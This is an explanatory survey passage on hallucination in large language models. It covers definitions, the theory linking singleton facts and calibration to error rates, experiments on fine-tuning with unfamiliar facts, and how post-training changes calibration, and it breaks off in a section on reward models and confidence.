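# Hallucination in large language models: causes, measurement and mitigation

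## What is a hallucination?

Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text how to continue the text a user gives them. They run chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These assistants sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as they state everything else. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

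*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reports how three assistants answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are made up, and Claude's does not fit the letters. One real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain, which appears in a diagram in the same article.

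The plausibility of these answers matters as much as the error. Each is a phrase the abbreviation could stand for, so nothing prompts a reader to check it. ChatGPT noted that the letters can mean different things, but it stated the meaning it had made up without qualification. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the same research, defines hallucinations more briefly as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The longer definition includes "unsupported" to cover cases where the model is given a document and adds something the document does not contain.

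### Where the answer comes from

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of one-step probabilities, where the bar means "given":

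p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

When a model samples its next token, it doesn't have to pick the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, so the same question can produce different answers. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three different wrong dates for his birthday.

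A language model always has a next token to pick, because the probabilities at each step add up to one whether or not the training text contained the fact. Take the prompt "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A model that has learned the patterns of English sentences, but whose training text didn't include this date, will still favour the names of months and then numbers, so it will produce a well-formed date. With no information about which date is right, it will be correct about once in 365 tries. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and the model will produce it only if training has made it likely at that point.

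Training sets the probabilities in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model works through the text and adjusts its internal numbers to give more probability to the token that came next. OpenAI points out that nobody labels the sentences true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent writing. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example conversations, learning from human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. These later stages reduce false statements but do not remove all of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces some errors even from error-free text, and that the usual ways of scoring models then reward guessing.

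### False compared with what?

Factuality is whether a statement agrees with the world, and faithfulness is whether it agrees with the source text or prompt that the model received. The PGGB question came with no document, so only factuality applies to it. Both apply when a model is asked to summarise a news article.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides unfaithful statements into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In the survey's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the survey's example of this type, the summary states that China has already begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the article,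 which does not mention China, reports only that trials have started and that a vaccine is unlikely within the year.

The sentence about China may well be true. Ji and colleagues note that such additions can supply useful background, though most researchers treat them with caution because they can't be verified from the source. Additions are more acceptable in chatty dialogue than in a summary, which should add nothing to its source.

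A summary can also be faithful but false, as it would be if the Ebola article had misprinted the year of approval as 2016 and the summary repeated it. A checker that compared the summary with the article would pass it, while one that used the historical record would fail it and count the newspaper's mistake against the model.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats such choices as part of the definition itself. It defines a hallucination as an inaccurate model of the world that shows in the output, and requires anyone who alleges one to first specify three things: the reference world (what counts as true), the inputs that the model could see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. In the misprint case, the summary is a hallucination if the policy takes the historical record as truth, but not if it takes the article as truth. These choices need to be specified because two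 benchmarks that choose differently can report different hallucination rates for the same model.

### Cases that resist a yes or no

Even when people agree on the standard for judging hallucination, they disagree about particular sentences. Van Deemter's 2024 article *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* discusses this problem, and Kalai and colleagues cite it for the difficulty that one response can contain several vague claims. They avoid the difficulty by proving their results about an abstract set of errors and leaving the edge cases to others. That works for a theorem, but a person marking real answers has to decide the edge cases.

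*Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) collects cases from applied work. One computer-written basketball report stated that Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but he played for the other team, so most readers will be misled even though the statement about him is true. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because he judges a text by what readers end up believing. A definition that requires a false statement would exclude it. Other cases depend on vague words, such as whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". In another case, a medical summary reports both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with colon cancer, so it must contain an error, even if nobody can tell which statement is wrong.

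Reiter also objects to judging systems by how many hallucinations they produce. A consultation summary that wrongly says the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations do harm.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for errors that the model states without expressing doubt. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also ran a small survey of 24 first authors on such papers. In it, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty,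 but only 4 reported having done so in their own work.

Their proposal is sensible but harder to apply than it looks. They ask a model each question in many equivalent wordings, under several instructions and sampling settings. If every answer is wrong but at least one expresses uncertainty, they label the question "expressed uncertainty" rather than "hallucination". But a user cares about the answer to the wording they typed. The model could confidently invent that answer, and the question would still not be labelled "hallucination" if the model said "I don't know" to another wording.

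### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

The name is in dispute as well, and each candidate carries a picture of what the model is doing.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces the word "hallucination" to psychiatry, where it means a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. Ji and colleagues trace its use in computing to computer vision, where it was first a positive term for filling in missing detail, for instance to sharpen a low-resolution picture. It later came to mean objects that an image-captioning program reported but that were not in the image, and then false or unfaithful text. A language model answering a question about an abbreviation does not perceive anything, so the word misleadingly suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes sees things that are not there.

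"Confabulation" is also a clinical term for when patients, often with brain damage, fill a gap in memory with a false story without intending to deceive. Applied to a model, it implies that the model fills a gap in its stored knowledge with a fluent invention, which is a fair description of the PGGB answers. Kim and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an error that no rewording, instruction or sampling setting they try can correct. If some variation does recover the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". That term comes from a well-known puzzle in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. These labels depend on how many variations are tried. A further rewording can always turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but not the reverse, so the measured share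 of confabulations is an upper limit on what the model cannot retrieve. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

Some researchers would rather use neither word. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of the researchers preferred "fabrication". That term describes the output fairly well, but in everyday English it suggests a deliberate act.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit" rather than "hallucination". They use the term in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Language Log quotes in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post about their paper. For Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do, and what he says need not be false. Hicks and his co-authors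 broaden the term to any speech produced with indifference to its truth, and call it "soft" bullshit when there is no intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's purposes.

They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its being designed to produce text that resembles a person's, which makes the text convincing but only incidentally true. In either case, they conclude, the output is at least soft bullshit. They also hold that the term "hallucination" misleads people about the remedy, because it suggests that better inputs would fix a faulty perception.

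The first case proves little by itself, because a rock has no intention to tell the truth either. The three philosophers have to add that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. The second case describes a base model better than it describes an assistant whose post-training rewarded correct answers. They reply that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance and still be indifferent to the truth. That may be true, but the word then applies to every output, as they accept, and a term that covers correct answers such as "Paris" as well as errors such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is no use for counting errors. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but it refers specifically to false and unsupported statements, and most of the research uses it.

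A hallucination is not a lie on any of these accounts. To lie, a model would have to represent a statement as false while making it, and make it in order to be believed. Nothing in the PGGB exchange suggests that the assistants had the right expansion and withheld it. Semantic illusions are a harder case, because the model gives the correct answer when the question is worded differently. But a person who answers "two" to the question about Moses is not lying either, even though she knows that it was Noah who took the animals on the ark.

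### Abstention and calibration

A model that lacks an answer can abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues would also have accepted a request for more context in reply to the PGGB question. A factual question with a single right answer thus has three possible outcomes: a correct answer, an error or an abstention. Hedged replies such as "I am not sure, but maybe..." are hard to classify this way. Kim and colleagues group them with abstentions, while a grader who looks only at the answer itself would mark them right or wrong.

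Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be correct, and therefore on how reliably its confidence indicates this. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. The model can state a confidence figure in words, or researchers can compute one from its token probabilities. The standard comparison is with weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

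Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct, though the exact number will vary by chance. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so 77 or 83 correct answers would be unremarkable. A score of 60, five standard deviations below 80, would indicate that the model is overconfident, and a score of 95 would indicate that it is underconfident.

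A model can be well calibrated with little information. For example, a model with no information about a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it then names a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Naming the date without mentioning those odds is a hallucination, even though the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

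## Why does learning to predict text produce false statements?

Some false statements come from the training text. Pretraining pushes a model to give high probability to the text it is trained on, and web text contains many errors. If most pages on a subject repeat a myth, a model that repeats it will predict those pages better than one that states the truth.

### Misconceptions that models imitate

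Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers "imitative falsehoods". They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people get wrong because of a popular belief, and tested the models of the time on them. The best model, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94% of a sample of 250.

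Within a family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. The scoring could explain part of this trend, because it counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, and the small models' answers had less substance. But larger models also did worse at choosing between fixed answers, where a vague answer is not an option, and they did better on questions with the same syntax that did not involve a misconception. It is therefore more likely that the larger models were less truthful because they were better at imitating misconceptions in their training text.

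The 58% does not estimate how often GPT-3 repeated myths in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues produced 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. The results are also five years old, and OpenAI's 2025 preprint lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. These errors are presumably easier to fix than most, because the training text usually contains the correct answer as well as the myth.

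### Facts that appear too rarely

A few facts appear on the web again and again, but most appear rarely, and researchers call the rare ones the "long tail". *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) identified the people, places and things named in pretraining datasets, then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of each test question and its answer. A model's ability to answer depended on that count. *CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a dataset for testing commonsense reasoning about obscure subjects, describes this relationship as causal as well as correlational.

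Larger models learned more of the facts that appear rarely in their training data, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about those facts well. Models have grown a great deal since then, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that scaling has improved average performance, but that models still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

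The rarity of a fact in the training text explains why a model lacks it, but not why the model makes a false statement instead of giving no answer. Cleaning the training text would not obviously help.

### Generating text and judging it

Any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally produce a false one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala asked how often a model that predicts text well must do so, even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues later generalized the result by comparing generating text with judging whether a text is valid.

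Their argument assumes that the training text contains no errors. Let X be the set of plausible texts, which for simplicity is finite. X consists of the valid texts, V, and the errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The training text comes from a probability distribution p, which gives E no probability. The base model is another distribution over X, p̂ (read "p-hat"), which training has fitted to samples from p. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E.

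A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites a random document from its error-free training text. A model that matched the training distribution p exactly would also make none, but learning p that precisely would take a prohibitive amount of data. Since the proof can't show that every model errs, it has to show that models err if they do what pretraining trains them to do.

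In a hypothetical test called "Is It Valid?", each item has a 50% chance of being a text drawn from p, which is always valid, and a 50% chance of being an error drawn from E, with every error equally likely. The task is to label each item valid or erroneous.

A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and label it an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would have if a model spread all of its output evenly over the errors. The share of items that this rule mislabels is err_iiv (the letters stand for "is it valid"). The theorem is:

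err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. To define δ, let T be the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between how often the model's output falls in T and how often real text does.

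The proof is short. The rule can mislabel an item in two ways:

- **It can accept an error.** The test presents any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|). If the rule accepts that error, the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. Every mislabelled error therefore adds at least double its weight to err.
- **It can reject a valid text.** Half of the test items come from p, so twice the rate of these mistakes is the share of real text that falls below the threshold. The model's own output must fall below the threshold about as often, to within δ. Little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| down there. The rest consists of errors.

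Adding the two cases gives the theorem. It does not depend on the kind of neural network or on generating one word at a time. The same bound would apply to a system that produced whole documents in one step, so hallucination cannot be blamed solely on openings such as "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", which commit a model to producing a date.

The theorem relates one error rate to another, so it does not show by itself that hallucination is common. If a model's probabilities separate valid texts from errors, err_iiv is zero and the bound does not imply that the model will make any errors. Spelling, for example, follows patterns, and base models rarely misspell. Using the theorem to predict hallucination requires a separate reason to think that some kind of text is hard to classify.

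### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The quantity δ is a weaker version of the calibration check described in section 1. It measures the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that fall in T, the set of texts to which the model gives relatively high probability. One can estimate δ by sampling from both and counting. If 70% of the model's output falls in T but only 50% of real text does, δ is 0.2 and the model is overconfident about the texts in T.

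Pretraining pushes against such a gap. It minimises a quantity called cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts drawn from p. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in T by a number s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. At s = 1, which leaves the model as it was, the slope of the loss with respect to s is

p̂(T) − p(T)

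and the size of that slope is δ. In the example the slope is +0.2, so a slightly smaller s would lower the loss, and training has not yet reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this one adjustment should end up with δ near zero.

This is a weak requirement. A model that gave every text in X the same probability would have δ = 0 without having learned anything. There is also some direct evidence that real base models are calibrated. OpenAI reprints a plot showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, though choosing among four answers is a narrower task than generating free text.

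### Birthdays the model has never seen

Birthdays are a hard classification problem when the training text omits them for a large group of people. The example assumes that these birthdays are spread evenly over 365 days, and that the training text always gives a date when it answers a birthday question. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention. In a version of the theorem that covers questions as well as free-standing texts, the middle term is then 2/364, or about 0.5%.

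No pattern connects a name with a birthday, so the model's probabilities cannot distinguish a right date from a wrong one. The model does no better than chance on the test, so its error rate, err_iiv, is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 0.0055 − δ, so a calibrated model must give the wrong birthday for at least 99.4% of these people.

The table works this out for three models.

| What the model does for every unseen person | Actual error rate | 2 · err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors |
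|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the 365 dates at random | 99.7% | 1 | 0 | 99.4% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 1 | 1 | below zero |
| Always says "1 January" | 99.7% | 1 | 0.997 | below zero |

The random guesser is calibrated and nearly always wrong. The model that abstains avoids the bound only by being as miscalibrated as possible, because it always gives a response that never appears in the training text. Pretraining would penalise it heavily. The third model shows that a miscalibrated model can still make errors, even though the bound no longer guarantees them.

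Kalai and colleagues allow for abstentions in the training text, but adding them helps less than one would expect. Suppose the text has "I don't know" in place of a date for 40% of these people. A calibrated model then learns to abstain about 40% of the time and guess a date the other 60%, and nearly all of those guesses are wrong. The abstentions reflect what the text's writers didn't know, which in this setting is unrelated to what the model doesn't know.

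### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The result for unseen birthdays is useful only if we know roughly how many birthdays are unseen. No one can count these directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their number from the data at hand, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose a training set has N statements of people's birthdays. If any one of them had come last, it would have been new exactly when that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the set. So the fraction of statements whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate (sr), estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

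The algebra confirms the argument. Let μ(c) be the probability that a given statement is about person c. The expected chance that the next statement concerns someone new is the sum over all people of

μ(c) · (1 − μ(c))ᴺ

because person c must be missing from N statements and then come up. The expected singleton rate is the sum of

μ(c) · (1 − μ(c))ᴺ⁻¹

because person c must come up in one statement and be missing from the other N − 1. The two sums differ by at most 1/N.

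Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear there only once. If new birthday questions come up with the same frequencies, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the training text at all. A calibrated base model will guess on those questions and nearly always be wrong, so it should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions overall.

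These errors are about people who are missing from the training text. The argument still holds for a model that perfectly memorises everyone who appears only once, because these singletons matter as an indication of how much is missing.

Turning this into a theorem takes one more idea, which Kalai and colleagues call the key trick in their supplement. The training text contains nothing about an unseen person's birthday, so the result is the same if one imagines nature choosing that birthday after training has finished. The model's probabilities are fixed by then. Whatever labels they give to the 365 dates, a date chosen at random makes the classifier wrong half of the time on average. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

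err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is again the 364 wrong dates for each person, and the term with N allows for bad luck in the sample. With 100 million birthday statements that term is about 1.5 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18% for a calibrated model. With 10,000 statements the term is 90 points, and the bound guarantees nothing.

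The guarantee is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every birthday in the training text and, for everyone else, picks a date at random with equal probability. In the example with 100 million statements, it errs on at most about 20.1% of questions. The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of a real training set.

### Capitals, references and letter counts

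Most country capitals appear many times in any large body of web text. Their singleton rate is about zero, so the bound does not require any errors, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong. The same is true of famous people's birthdays. Einstein's appears in many places, while a less famous person's might appear only once, in an obituary.

Even a singleton rate of zero doesn't guarantee correct answers. Language models are notorious for inventing references, for example, although Kalai and colleagues expect references to have a low singleton rate. Academics publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on its writer's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in the reference lists of other articles.

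This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a lower bound, but something else must cause these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is poorly suited to the task, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. That is plausible, but they infer it by ruling out other causes. They don't report how often references occur in training data, and many obscure articles may be mentioned less often than their argument assumes.

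The theory also covers poor models. If no model of a given type can do well on the "Is It Valid?" test, then err_iiv is large for all of them, and so is their error rate. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose the text to complete is equally often "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the choices are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability, q, each time. It errs with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", which averages to one half however much text it is trained on.

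Counting letters is a more recent example. In May 2025, the OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and their preprint reports answers as high as 6 and 7 from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The question contains the information needed, so missing facts can't be the cause. But the model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and found one D. If the two models had similar training text, as the researchers assume, their answers differ because of how they handle the task.

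Arithmetic errors can have a similar source. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 answering "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. They contrast such errors with myths copied from the training text, because a model that learned that text better would make fewer arithmetic mistakes but could well repeat more myths.

Some questions have answers that are too hard to compute. No practical program can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so a model that offers a decryption is almost certainly guessing. Other questions differ from anything common in the training text. The OpenAI preprint's example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong.

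### Testing the prediction

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related by building training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They call singletons "monofacts".

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records, drawn with repeats, each giving an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. It then generated 10,000 records of its own. A bigram model can easily combine parts of two true records into a false one. If a director has made several films, the model may follow the director's name with the genre of another of those films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate (the share of generated records that were false) rose roughly in a straight line from about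 0 to about 50%.

A slope of one half does not necessarily contradict the theory. In the simplified bound, errors rise one for one with singletons, but the full bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly. They found that the exact coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data, and they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of change.

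They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies with seven attributes, such as hometown, college and employer. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations, and the models learned faster.

If the theory is right, a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this while holding the singleton rate fixed, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last third of training. In the smallest T5 model, miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. They suggest that the repetition makes the model more likely to generate facts it has learned well, so it guesses less often. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same as before the change, while a model trained without the repetition kept slowly improving.

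The two GPT-2 models behaved differently from T5. Repeating examples late in training made them hallucinate more, and repeating them early reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. This matters because GPT-2 is closer in design to current chat models than T5 is. The theory allows hallucination to fall when calibration gets worse, but it does not predict which kinds of miscalibration will reduce it.

Kalai and colleagues say Miao and Kearns's work largely corroborates their account, and the direction of the effects does match. But the work tested small, old models on structured facts, and its language models learned those facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Miao and Kearns also disclose that Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so it is not fully independent.

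### What the theory assumes

The singleton result assumes that each right answer is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is independent of all the others. Birthdays nearly meet this condition, but native languages don't, because a model can often infer a person's native language from their name and place of birth. It would then do better on unseen people than the singleton rate implies. Most questions people ask fall between these two cases, and the theory gives no way to determine where a given question falls.

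The theory also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues ensure this for dates by fixing the format, and they expect more hallucination when a fact can take several forms. They further assume that the training text is free of errors and that questions come up in use with the same frequencies as in training. These two simplifications probably lead the theory to understate errors in practice.

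The framework also ignores the severity of errors and what the user meant but didn't say. It treats a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like a biography that is wrong throughout. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is unhelpful, but the framework cannot classify it as an error because neither the prompt nor the answer reveals the ambiguity.

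The most important restriction is to base models. The OpenAI preprint describes a simple program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem still applies to this program, and implies that it must be miscalibrated wherever valid and false answers are hard to tell apart. Kalai and colleagues accept the same conclusion for assistants, which they think should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration as measured by δ, which requires a model's output to resemble its training text. An assistant could abstain far more often than is typical in that text and still be right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure.

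## How does later training change how often a model guesses?

Post-training usually has three stages, which reward different things. Supervised fine-tuning rewards matching example answers written by people or other models. Preference learning rewards the kind of answer people prefer when comparing two. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions to problems, often in maths or code, and a program rewards those that reach the correct answer.

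All three can reduce falsehoods that the model already has the knowledge to avoid, such as the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that OpenAI's preprint mentions. Training on examples and preferences that favour refuting a myth makes the model more likely to refute it.

Post-training does not supply a birthday that the model has never seen. The model can only guess or abstain, and post-training often encourages it to guess. The example answers used in training mostly answer the question rather than abstain. If a correct final answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models score answers the same way.

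### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Researchers had long suspected that a model learns to make things up when it is trained on example answers that state facts it did not learn in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with short factual questions built from the Wikidata database.

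They first sorted the questions by whether the model already knew the answer. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they recorded 17 answers, or 170 per question. One was the model's top answer, meaning the answer it gives when it always picks the likeliest token, and the other 16 were sampled at a higher temperature.

| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
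|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, a sampled answer sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size, in which 0 to 100% of the examples were Unknown, and trained a copy of the model on each for up to 50 passes through the data. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The model answered every question, so any drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in errors.

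Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, and longer training usually made the drop larger. The model learned the Known examples (the other three categories) much faster than the Unknown ones. With an equal mix of the two, accuracy was 43.0% when the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the point where the model did best on a separate set of questions. By then it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

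Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped early, but it prevented most of the later decline. The harm therefore came from learning the new facts, and merely having them in the data did little. Across all the runs, a straight-line fit gave

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

where K and U are the Known and Unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a fraction of the whole fine-tuning set. The pattern also held for kinds of question that were absent from fine-tuning, though there the coefficient on U was only −3.0.

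A model fine-tuned only on Unknown examples shows the damage most clearly. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". When they then trained a model on an equal mix of Known and Unknown examples, 61.8% of the answers it gave were correct, however long it trained, but it answered fewer than 60% of the questions.

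These results came from one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They used 8,000 facts that the model reliably knew and 8,000 that it did not. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Without the new facts, accuracy ended at about 96%. This shows that the effect is not peculiar to PaLM, although the replication is not independent because Gekhman worked on both papers.

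The two papers explain the effect differently. The 2024 paper suggests that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model made-up facts about entities whose names were either realistic or random strings of characters. If the habit were the cause, both kinds of entity should cause similar forgetting. Instead, the entities with realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while the random strings caused almost none, even with a million new facts. A model that had learned that the fictional "Bergadena" is in Greece then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

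New facts therefore seem to interfere with similar facts that the model has already stored. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites supporting evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. On this account, fine-tuning makes the model get more answers wrong without making it guess more often, since it answers as many questions as before.

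Developers can avoid much of this loss. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier output probabilities, which cut the 15-point drop to about 2 points while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below the base model's.

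### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training affects confidence is a pair of plots in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

Post-training did not make the model less knowledgeable. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The plots also don't show that the model hallucinated more after post-training. Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that post-training reduced hallucination but also made the model less calibrated.

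Newer measurements suggest that calibration depends on the kind of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which favours calibration, while preference learning uses a loss that does not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B, measuring confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. The version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of answers, was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

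*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning in models that take both images and text. On one test, calibration error rose from 0.075 to 0.105 in LLaVA-7B but stayed at about 0.07 in Qwen-VL, and both models became more accurate.

### Why preference learning can reward high confidence

People cannot grade every answer a model gives in training. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence affects these scores. They added a confidence rating from 0 to 10 to each answer in existing pairs of better and worse answers.

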